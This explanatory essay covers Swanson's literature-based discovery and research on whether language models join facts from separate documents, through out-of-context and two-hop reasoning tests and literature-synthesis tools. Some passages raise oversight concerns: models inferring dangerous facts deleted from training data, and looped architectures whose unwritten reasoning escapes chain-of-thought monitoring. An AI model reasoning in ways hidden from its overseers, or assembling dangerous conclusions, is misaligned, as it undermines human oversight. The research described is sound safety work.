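# Can language models draw new conclusions from published science, and when would that be dangerous?

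## What does it mean for knowledge to lie hidden in published papers?

Literature-based discovery is the search for conclusions that published research supports but no publication states. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began the field in 1986 using little more than a medical database and the titles of articles. Developers have since trained large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on far more text than any person could read, which has revived interest in Swanson's idea. Researchers want to know whether a model can combine findings from separate papers to reach a new conclusion, and some also worry about which conclusions it might reach.

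Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers narrow so sharply that blood stops reaching them. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes his steps. Swanson began with articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood, with red cells that did not deform easily. He then searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil lowers the viscosity of blood and makes red cells more deformable. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelets tend to clump in Raynaud's patients and that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces clumping. No paper had connected the findings on Raynaud's with those on fish oil, and Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with the condition.

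### The ABC model

The general pattern is now called the ABC model. Some papers show that A affects B, others show that B affects C, and so A may affect C. In Swanson's case, A is fish oil, B is the state of the blood and C is Raynaud's. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using the model. In closed discovery, a researcher already suspects that A and C are connected and looks for the Bs that might explain how. In open discovery, the researcher starts with only A or C and has to find the other two.

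Swanson was looking for what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains the phrase as published knowledge that is hidden in separate fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. The knowledge is public because anyone with access to a library can read the parts, but it stays undiscovered until someone reads them together.

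There are far too many possible connections to check. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in the subject headings of the main medical database, which makes over 300 million possible pairs. In a random sample of 846 substance-disease pairs, he found no article from 1965 to 1987 for 789 of them. The absence of a paper joining A and C is therefore normal, and very weak evidence that there is anything to find.

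Counting shared B terms does not narrow down the candidates much either. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program ranks everything that shares intermediate terms with Raynaud's, and fish oil comes 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson later connected with migraine, comes 166th on the migraine list, and both rank even lower under a more refined statistical measure. So Arrowsmith, the software Swanson went on to build with Neil Smalheiser, only listed the terms that two sets of articles had in common, and a researcher decided which of them could be part of a real biological pathway.

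### Magnesium, and what the trials found

The magnesium case is messier than most retellings suggest, because other people had directly connected magnesium and migraine before Swanson did, as he himself recounts. In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, which he had found by studying the two literatures separately. But in 1967 K. H. Simon had claimed to have stopped migraine attacks with an injection of a magnesium salt, in six sentences inside a book on the pharmacology of magnesium. In 1973 H. Vosgerau reported the same in ten patients, in a German journal article with both "migraine" and "magnesium" in its title. That article was cited twice in the next fifteen years.

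Swanson discussed these reports in 1988, along with two relevant papers from 1985. Over the next decade, Vosgerau's article and the 1985 papers together received about 57 citations, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson. Swanson guessed that too little was known in 1973 about how magnesium could influence migraine for anyone to take Vosgerau seriously. If he was right, he partly rediscovered a forgotten result, and his new contribution was a set of mechanisms that made it believable.

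The evidence for the fish oil hypothesis falls short of confirmation, although Kastrin and colleagues, like many others, write that clinical research later confirmed it. Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, of Albany Medical College, ran the trial that people usually have in mind, giving 32 patients with Raynaud's twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Their full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), gives the median time before cold brought on an attack in the fish-oil group as 31.3 minutes at the start and 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which no other disease causes, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of eleven on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease did not benefit.

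Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented this trial as support for his approach. It gave some support, but it was only one small laboratory trial of how fingers respond to cold. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) later pooled the randomised trials, including three on essential fatty acids, and found no significant differences for any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the pooled trials were old and poor, so it seems better to conclude that nobody knows whether the supplements work than that they don't.

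Magnesium has done somewhat better, though two placebo-controlled trials had conflicting results. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), with 81 patients, attacks fell by 41.6% on magnesium and by 15.8% on placebo. In *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996), which used a slightly lower daily dose, ten patients in each group responded, and the researchers stopped early, after 69 patients. *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2018), a systematic review, included five trials that met its quality standard. Three of them favoured magnesium, and the reviewers graded it "possibly effective". In a later review, *Magnesium and Migraine*, the researchers were more confident that it works. Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence, did not publish the plan for its own review, *Magnesium supplementation for migraine prophylaxis*, until November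 2025.

After almost forty years, one of Swanson's two ideas looks moderately promising and the other remains open. That is a respectable result for an outsider to medicine working from other people's papers, but it falls well short of two confirmed discoveries. The field that grew out of these ideas has stayed small. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and two other practitioners count about 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups. Experiments have confirmed some of these, but the four acknowledge that working biomedical researchers have made little use of the field's tools.

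### Why nobody joins the pieces

The obvious reason knowledge stays hidden is that nobody can keep up with everything published, so scientists specialise and each sees only a fragment. In the early 1980s, doctors treating cold fingers and researchers studying diet and blood viscosity had no particular reason to follow each other's work.

Some papers have hardly any readers. Smalheiser and colleagues point to articles that no living person has read, because they came out in obscure journals or because no internet index covers them. A paper's language can also limit its readership, as Vosgerau's choice of German may have done. Two fields may also study the same B under different names, in which case a search that matches words will miss the connection even when both papers are in the database. Builders of the older tools dealt with this by mapping papers onto fixed lists of approved terms,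 but Kastrin and colleagues note that their searches worked best in areas the lists already covered well.

Knowledge can also lie hidden when one article raises a hypothesis, another happens to test it, and no one connects the two. In other cases, the evidence is in pieces too small and too different to pool. For example, several doctors might each publish a report on a single odd case, and only someone who compares the reports would notice that the cases are similar.

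### Retrieval, deduction, hypothesis and primary research

People use the word "discovery" for many different things that can come from reading papers, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion about language models. Suppose a museum wants to know the age of an undated seascape it owns.

Suppose a curator wrote in the museum's newsletter in 1931 that the artist's receipt for the picture was dated 1824, and everyone has since forgotten the newsletter. Finding it in the archive is retrieval. This may take skill and may settle the matter, but the answer was already in print. Vosgerau's ten patients were an example of this.

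Now suppose there is no newsletter. A historian of the paint trade has shown that nobody made the pigment harbour blue before 1820. A chemist, writing in a different journal, lists harbour blue among the pigments in this picture's sky. It follows that somebody painted that sky in 1820 or later. This is a deduction, so if both papers are right, the conclusion must be right, although neither paper states it. It does not follow that the picture itself dates from 1820 or later, because a restorer could have repainted the sky.

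A third paper reports that most artists who used harbour blue did so in the 1820s, before a cheaper blue drove it off the market. Someone who reads all three papers might propose that the seascape dates from the 1820s. That is a sensible hypothesis, but the seascape could date from 1850 even if all three papers are correct.

Or the museum could take the picture off the wall and count the growth rings in its wooden panel to work out when the tree was alive. The ring count isn't in anything the museum could read, so this is primary research, which means producing new evidence by experiment, measurement or original computation, and learning from it.

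Latent knowledge is a conclusion that published findings entail or strongly suggest but that no publication states. The date of the sky and the guess about the 1820s are both examples. The receipt is not, because the newsletter gave its date, and the ring count is not, because someone had to count the rings to get it. Literature synthesis means combining findings from several publications into a conclusion without making new observations.

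Swanson's fish oil proposal was a hypothesis, but he described the two literatures as "logically related", which makes the proposal sound like a deduction. *EpiphaNet* treats open discovery as a form of abduction, which is reasoning that produces a new hypothesis to fit the known facts. That description seems more accurate.

### Why an ABC link is not a proof

"Affects" is not a transitive relation, so A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. The ABC model is appealing partly because it looks like a valid argument about a transitive relation, such as "taller than": if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl.

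A reading lamp that warms a cool room from 15 degrees to 16 affects the air temperature, and air temperature affects whether a bar of chocolate on the table melts. But the lamp makes no difference to whether the chocolate melts, because that happens somewhere above 30 degrees and the lamp's effect is too small. The lamp might also make no difference because a thermostat turns the heating down by as much as the lamp puts in, or because the lamp and the chocolate are in different rooms, so that "the temperature" refers to something different in each statement.

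The argument for fish oil could fail in several ways. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or the body might compensate. The people in the dietary studies might differ from people with Raynaud's. The reports on Raynaud's also established only that patients tend to have viscous blood. The viscous blood may contribute to the attacks, but if the disease thickens the blood, or something else causes both, thinning it would do nothing for the fingers. Only a trial can distinguish these possibilities. In the Albany trial, the results differed between two groups of patients with the same symptoms, which nobody could have predicted from the ABC diagram.

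A hypothesis can be correct but too obvious to be interesting. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example that if the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too. That is quite likely to be true, but a specialist would think of it without a computer. The further a hypothesis departs from what people already know, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. We therefore learn little about a discovery system by counting its correct predictions unless we also know how obvious they were.

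### Where language models come in

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, including scientific papers, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions improve. They then train it further on example answers and on tasks that people or other programs can score. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, and the model works from its input, which consists of the user's question, any instructions, the conversation so far and any added documents. It cannot look up the papers it was trained on and has only what training left of them in its parameters. Retrieval makes up for this by searching a collection for relevant documents and adding them to the input, so that the model can work from their actual wording. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model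 writes out before it answers. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model connecting A to C can write down B first and reason from there.

A model can therefore receive the two halves of an ABC argument in two ways. Both may appear in its training data, perhaps in unrelated documents, or a modern search pipeline may put them side by side in its input. A model that can combine them in one case may not be able to in the other.

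Older tools mostly predicted links between pairs of isolated concepts, as Kastrin and colleagues point out, and were rarely used outside biomedicine, where free, well-organised databases were available. A language model can work with whole passages in any field, including the sentences about dose, patients and conditions that determine whether "A affects B" and "B affects C" can be combined. In principle that should help with the failures in the lamp and chocolate examples, though any conclusion the model draws this way is still a hypothesis that needs testing.

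Literature synthesis is also dual-use, meaning that the same steps can serve beneficial or harmful ends. Swanson later applied his method to a question about biological weapons. The danger a harmful conclusion would add depends largely on how much practical work someone would still have to do to act on it.

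## Can a model join facts it read in separate documents during training?

Suppose a model's training data included the reports on Raynaud's patients and the studies of fish oil, in documents that never mention each other. If someone asked the model what might help cold fingers, without including those documents in the input, it could connect the two only by out-of-context reasoning. This means drawing a conclusion from facts that were in the training data but are not in the current input.

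Researchers have mostly studied two forms of joining facts across training documents. In the inductive form, many documents each give weak evidence about one hidden fact. In the compositional form, one document links A to B, another links B to C, and the model has to get from A to C. Language models can do both to some extent. For years they were surprisingly bad at the compositional form unless they could write out their steps, but the newest models are much better at it.

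### Many weak clues to one hidden fact

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the concern that a model could piece together a dangerous fact from hints scattered across its training documents, even if a developer had deleted every explicit statement of that fact.

Their definition starts with a hidden, or latent, value z, such as a place, a number or a rule. One procedure generates training documents from z, so that each document depends on z but none states it. Another generates test questions from the same z. These look quite different from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z. The researchers train the model on the documents, then ask the questions without including any of the documents in the input. A model that answers well has done inductive out-of-context reasoning.

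In one experiment, z was the location of a city. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of documents. Each document gave the distance or direction between a renamed city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney.

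A single distance from Sydney fits every point on a huge ring around it. A second distance, from another city, leaves the two points where the rings cross, and a third will usually pick out one of them. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of the unknown one, so that the model could not simply use a nearby city's location. They also added noise to the distances so that it could not match them to figures it had memorised.

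They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per disguised city. The copies could estimate new distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. When asked which city a name stood for, they answered correctly 56% of the time. They also assigned an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, a task that required working out the country first. The fine-tuning data contained no questions about names, countries or food, and the models wrote no reasoning before they answered.

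A model might often name Paris just because Paris is famous, so the researchers checked how often a model gave the same answer when asked about the other disguised cities. The models clearly beat that baseline.

The other four tasks replaced the city with something more abstract:

- **Coins.** Each document showed the results of flipping a biased coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, so the model had to pool a lot of documents. Its direct answers were often wrong. But from the probabilities it gave to each answer, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for the larger GPT-4.
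- **Functions.** Each document gave one input and one output of an unnamed rule, such as "add 14". GPT-3.5 could often write out the rule as computer code and run it backwards. It could also combine two rules, though only slightly better than the baseline and only after practising on combinations of other rules.
- **Mixture of functions.** The outputs came from two rules at once, and the documents gave no name or hint that there were rules to find. Models picked out the right pair more often than the baseline, but still did poorly.
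- **Parity.** Several variables each held 0 or 1, and each document gave only whether the sum of a few of them was odd or even. GPT-3.5 put 80% probability, on average, on the correct values.

When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's input, without letting it write out any reasoning, it did worse than the fine-tuned copies on all five tasks and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The comparison favored fine-tuning, which used up to 32,000 relevant examples, and the researchers had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. But the result helps to explain when the reasoning happened. If the model cannot identify a city from 200 distances in its input, the fine-tuned copies are unlikely to identify it by recalling the distances when someone asks. More likely, they learned the city's location during training.

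The results varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the question, and the models struggled with more complicated rules. The researchers concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to join facts this way in cases that mattered for safety. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and both models are now very old.

The bigger obstacle to applying this to science is the number of clues. A research literature rarely offers anything like five thousand tidy measurements of one city, all in much the same format. Grammar is a somewhat more natural test case, because models learn some constructions that are rare or absent in their training text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) investigates how they do this by estimating how much each training sentence contributed to an ability. For each of 15 constructions, the researchers set aside the sentences that displayed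 it directly and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Retraining without those 60,000 hurt the model's grasp of the construction more than removing a comparable random group did, in all 15 cases and for all five models. Models therefore do learn from scattered, indirect evidence in ordinary text, but these tests involved 60,000 sentences per construction, far more than the few reports about blood that Swanson had.

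Some papers are also more reliable than others, and there is some evidence that models learn such differences between sources during training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses earlier experiments in which models were first given claims from several sources and then trained on text that agreed with some sources and contradicted others. The models learned more from the sources that had proved reliable. The paper explains this as abduction, since the hypothesis that a source is reliable would account for the later text.

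### Two facts with a shared middle term

A two-hop question requires joining two facts through a shared middle term. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the middle term, like Swanson's B, but each link here has one definite answer, so the conclusion is a deduction rather than a hypothesis.

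Famous facts make poor test material. Many web pages mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, for example, so a model may have memorised the connection. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing 693 pairs of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on these facts, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. The two facts in a pair always appeared in separate documents, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to join facts. The researchers held back the two-hop questions for the other 243.

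The models learned the individual facts perfectly. When they could write out their steps, they also did well on the new question of where Russ's spouse was born, but all four did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Two changes to the set-up improved the results. Llama began to answer some questions correctly when Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document or in the model's input. It also did better when they invented only the first fact and relied on Llama having already learned the second, which was real. For example, they trained Llama on the statement that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite programming language. Llama recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out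 any intermediate steps. Since no document could have connected a fictional woman to the creator of Scala, the model must have joined the facts itself. The researchers could not explain why using one real fact made such a difference.

A model can fail to join two facts even when both are in its input. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch and gave them a few short statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year, choosing from three years. None reliably beat guessing. The best got about half right, compared with one third for guessing, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researcher added 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated text. These were base models, which had not yet been trained on example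 answers and scored tasks.

With real facts, performance depends heavily on the type of middle term. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test that excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the middle term was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

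By January 2026, models had improved. Without writing out any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that required joining two facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but hardly anyone has had a reason to put those facts in one document. GPT-4, from 2023, had managed about 10% on two-fact questions. Gemini got 34% right when it had to join three facts and did about as badly as guessing with four. It got these scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after each question, which contain no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, it scored 46% with two facts and 18% with three. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because users cannot switch off its reasoning and the test relied on a workaround to suppress it.

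### Why the second step fails

The usual explanation is that the model recovers the middle term too late. A language model is a stack of layers. To produce a token, it passes information up through the stack once, and in the standard design nothing returns to a lower layer during that pass. Earlier research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If the fact about who performed *Imagine* is in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's wife is in layer 10, the model recovers "Lennon" only after passing the layer where it could have looked up Ono.

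This is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot account for the complete failure on invented facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were scattered across the layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. They also tried to force the right order by training the first facts only into Llama's lower layers and the second facts only into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at about chance level.

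They suspect that the model represents the middle term differently in each fact. When it learns "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to output Hay, but when it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to take Hay as an input. Nothing in training forces these two representations of Hay to be alike, so the result of the first lookup may not work as the input to the second.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside a small network to see where joining two facts fails. They trained the eight-layer network from scratch on made-up facts and some two-hop questions. It could answer a new two-hop question if the second fact had already served as the second step of a training question, but failed if that fact had appeared only on its own, even though it had learned both facts.

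The lower layers had recovered the middle term by layer 5. In a well-trained network, the researchers could replace the term's internal representation with one taken from a different fact about the same entity and still get the right answer. The upper layers failed because single-fact questions don't train them to use an intermediate result to look up another fact, which a two-hop question requires. When the network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers have already found the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output.

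This suggests sending the intermediate result back to the first layer. Zhang and colleagues did this with a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice, and it answered all the kinds of two-hop question that the ordinary network had failed on.

A few months later, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a loop was not enough for a network to join facts in their setting. They built two separate worlds of 500 entities each and taught their networks 5,000 single facts about each world, but showed them two-hop sentences about only the first. When tested on two-hop questions about the second, an ordinary network, a looped one and a more elaborate looped design each answered at most 1.2% correctly. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because looped networks seem to do better when training includes many more two-hop examples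 for each single fact, and Zhang and Chen used only a few.

The design that worked, called Baton, passes the middle term into the second loop in the form in which the network receives a word of text. Two of its three versions answered almost every question when training scored only the final answer. But developers train real language models to predict every token. Under that kind of training, the best version reached 78% accuracy on average, then partly lost the ability to combine facts as training continued, although it could still recall both facts separately.

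Chain of thought achieves much the same thing without a new design. Once the model has written "Lennon", the name enters at the bottom layer in the same form as in every training sentence about Lennon, and the model can use all its layers for the next lookup. This fits the results on invented facts, where the same models that failed when answering immediately did well when they wrote out the steps. The model still needs to have learned the relevant facts, and it has to come up with the right middle term.

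### How much newer models can do without writing

Models can now do a good deal of reasoning before they write anything. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested 14 models released between 2019 and 2026 on 43 sets of questions, using prompts and output rules that stopped the models from writing any reasoning. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by how long people needed to answer it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that length of time had been doubling roughly every year.

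GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, is well above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra got nearly everything right on many existing tests, so the researchers had to assume how it would do on harder ones. They had earlier expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028. The UK government's AI Security Institute independently estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems.

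Astra is also much better at combining facts. One set of questions involves a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model must count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The easiest version names the capital, and each harder version adds another step to finding it. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
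|---|---|---|
| "Belgrade" | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These percentages come from only 20 or 50 attempts at each version, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the models is far too large to be noise. Astra also probably didn't memorise the answers, because the questions are so contrived.

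Part of the explanation may be a loop, in which the model runs its layers more than once. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra does this, which alarmed safety researchers because people cannot read reasoning inside the network. OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That seems too small a change to explain such a jump, though a second pass might matter more than its length suggests if it gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in the early layers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers report that unwritten reasoning improves with some design changes and as base models get better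 at predicting text. If so, it will probably keep improving even in models without loops.

### From puzzles to published papers

Recent models often succeed at joining real facts learned in ordinary training, and findings from separate papers would be facts of this kind. The failures on invented facts therefore don't show that models cannot combine such findings. But the early experiments point to a difficulty for literature-based discovery. Models joined facts more easily when the facts had appeared in the same document. Authors tend to put two findings in the same document when somebody has already noticed that they are related, so undiscovered connections lack this advantage.

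The facts in these tests are also very well known. Even the harder Danube questions use geography that appears on thousands of web pages, and Astra already struggles when a chain of four or five steps includes a slightly obscure fact. A finding that appears in only one journal article, like Vosgerau's report on magnesium, may be too rare in the training data for the model to recall it at all.

Perhaps the largest gap is that a two-hop question gives the model the path to follow. "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" names the starting point and both links, so the model only has to look them up in order. Swanson started with only Raynaud's syndrome and had to find the connection to blood viscosity himself, and a model facing the same open question would have to do the same. A high score on two-hop questions is therefore good evidence that a model can follow a path to a conclusion, but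 weak evidence that it would find the path.

Unlike the fish oil case, the tests also don't require any judgement about whether two links really connect, because every performer in them has a definite spouse. And a model that goes from fish oil to Raynaud's in a single pass gives a scientist no steps to check, even if its conclusion is right.

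## What changes when the model can search for papers and reason over them?

A model that can search does not have to remember an obscure article such as Vosgerau's. But it still has to find the right papers among millions and decide which of a vast number of possible connections are worth investigating.

A full literature synthesis system would choose a question, retrieve papers, extract claims, propose links between the claims, check each link against the sources and rank the links that pass. Most existing systems do some of these steps well and leave others to a person or a crude rule.

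### Choosing a question and finding papers

With SKiM-GPT, a biomedical tool from the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin, the user chooses the question. In *SKiM-GPT*, Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who enters breast cancer as the A term, a list of human genes as possible B terms and a list of approved drugs as possible C terms. The user also writes a template for the hypothesis, for example that the drug treats the disease through its effect on the gene.

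Models can help with this step too. In *GAPMAP*, Salem, White and colleagues used almost 1,500 documents to test whether models could find gaps in biomedical knowledge. The models did well on both gaps that authors state outright and gaps that readers have to infer. But a gap only means that nobody has published on a question, and Swanson's count of disease and substance pairs suggests that most gaps exist for good reason.

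OpenScholar, built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, concentrates on retrieval. It searches 45 million open-access papers, using an index of short passages from their full texts, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). OpenScholar gives the passages relevant to a question to a model trained for scientific synthesis, which writes an answer with citations, then assesses and revises it.

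According to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the published paper, OpenScholar cited sources about as accurately as human experts, while GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations. OpenScholar also beat GPT-4o on correctness by 6.1% and beat PaperQA2, another literature tool, by 5.5%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its invented citations are weak evidence about today's models, but they show how badly a model could do without sources.

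Sixteen experts also compared OpenScholar's answers with answers written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time when it used a small model and 70% when it used GPT-4o, according to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*. Length may explain part of this preference. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives an average of 1,447 words with the small model and 706 with GPT-4o, compared with 424 for the human answers. A longer answer that covers more papers may well be more useful. The result is evidence that OpenScholar finds and summarises relevant work, but not that it can draw a conclusion that none of the papers contains.

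### Extracting claims and proposing links

Once a system has the papers, it needs their claims in a form it can combine. *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* (Preiss, 2025) uses a language model, Cohere's Command R+, to extract them. Given ten example abstracts with their factual claims, the model reduces each new abstract to short statements built on one of five verbs: treats, affects, augments, produces or stimulates. A simple program then joins these statements using Swanson's ABC rule to propose drugs for diseases. Preiss uses a program for this step because language models asked directly for new connections have tended to give established ones.

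Preiss compared the model with SemRep, a widely used program that extracts statements by fixed rules. From 1,472 articles on Raynaud's, the model got usable statements out of 519 and SemRep out of 430. Both methods got none from most of the articles, in some cases because the database held only a title. Less than 1% of the statements from the two methods matched exactly, partly because some were more specific than others. For example, the model wrote "coronary artery contractions" where SemRep wrote "Contraction", a B term that could connect a paper on the heart with one on childbirth.

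With the model's statements, the ABC rule reproduced four old discoveries, including fish oil for Raynaud's and magnesium for migraine, and listed fewer candidates than it did with SemRep's. The Raynaud's list fell from 99 to 33 and the migraine list from 3,693 to 1,400. The Alzheimer's list, where the target was the drug indomethacin, fell from 151,241 to 85,412, which is still too long for the drug's inclusion to be impressive.

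A more demanding test used papers from January and February 2023. The model's statements led to 124,086 candidate pairs, and 0.45% of these appeared as treatment claims in papers published from March 2023 to the end of 2024. SemRep's statements led to 207,123 pairs, of which 0.32% appeared. The model's list therefore had a higher share of pairs that appeared later, but fewer in total, about 560 compared with SemRep's 660. Preiss used SemRep to extract the later claims, which may have favoured SemRep's list. Both rates are probably too low, because most of the later papers in the database came out before May 2024, and a correct link might take many years to reach print.

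Preiss then used language models to remove candidates that were already common knowledge, but the filter removed too many. Of 50 drug treatments from clinical trials that had started in May 2024 or later, Command R+ classed 70% as already established. In nine of the ten judgements Preiss checked, a published link connected the new treatment with an existing one. In another case, the model classed the connection between anticonvulsants and a diabetic eye disease as known, then added that there was a rationale for investigating it further. A filter like this could easily remove hypotheses that are plausible enough to be worth a trial.

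Theorizer, a system from Ai2, uses language models to propose scientific theories based on published papers (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*). Given a question, it retrieves up to 100 papers and draws up a form listing the facts to look for. A cheap model fills in the form for each paper, and a stronger model reads all the completed forms and writes theories. Each theory contains one or more laws, with the conditions under which each law should hold and the evidence for it. The stronger model then revises the theories.

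This goes well beyond joining A to C. A theory can draw on dozens of papers, and stating the conditions under which each law holds guards against the error in the lamp and chocolate example. The researchers used 13,744 papers, all on artificial intelligence, and generated 2,856 theories, some of which the model wrote from memory alone for comparison.

### Checking the links and ranking what survives

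Many systems connect papers whose texts are similar, as measured with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. *HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is inadequate because similarity barely distinguishes papers that build on each other from papers that don't. The researchers assembled chains of medical papers in which each paper cited the one before and built on its findings, then made broken chains by swapping in papers that did not. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity of neighbouring papers was 0.988 in the valid chains and 0.987 in the broken ones.

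HypER is a small model trained to tell valid chains of papers from broken ones. When it also saw the hypothesis that the chain was supposed to lead to, training raised its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.86. Without the hypothesis, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.85. HypER was much worse at identifying which papers had broken the chain, with a score of only 0.30. The training labels were also unreliable. They came from a larger model, and experts who labelled a sample of 50 links agreed with it about 63% of the time.

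Better checking made only a small difference to the hypotheses. On valid chains, a score for how well HypER's explanations matched the papers rose from 0.305 to 0.327, much less than the variation between chains. HypER also scored higher on some broken chains than on the valid ones, so it isn't clear how much the score means. Medical experts gave its hypotheses an average of 4.2 out of 5 for feasibility and 3.2 for originality.

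SKiM-GPT checks a hypothesized link by reading abstracts. It first runs a statistical search for terms that appear together more often than expected by chance, and collects the abstracts that contain them. A small model discards irrelevant abstracts, such as those where "AHR" means "adjusted hazard ratio" rather than the gene. A large model then reads the rest and scores the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported), giving its reasons and the abstracts it used.

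Freeman and colleagues compared these scores with those of four experts on 14 hypotheses, and the typical scores pointed in the same direction for all 14. This is encouraging, but all four experts had co-written the paper, and two of them had chosen the hypotheses. The researchers also examined the 20 highest-ranked results of the breast cancer search. SKiM-GPT correctly accepted 16 and rejected three. It got the gene SLN wrong because those letters usually stand for "sentinel lymph node" in cancer research. Most of the accepted links involved established treatments, so the test shows that the system can weed out bad explanations in a well-studied area, but recognising a good new explanation is harder.

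The saving in labour is large. Each expert needed 8.4 hours to read 159 abstracts, while SKiM-GPT took about 14 minutes and cost $8.62.

Jansen and colleagues tested Theorizer with a backtest, which measures how well a model predicts findings withheld from it. Theorizer could use papers published up to June 2025. A second model turned each law into about five predictions and searched for papers from the following six months that tested them. The researchers compared theories written with and without retrieved papers. They also compared instructions to aim for accuracy with instructions to aim for novelty.

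| Instructions | Source of the theories | Tested predictions that later papers supported | Laws that any later paper tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | Memory | 88% | 45% |
| Be accurate | Retrieved papers | 90% | 51% |
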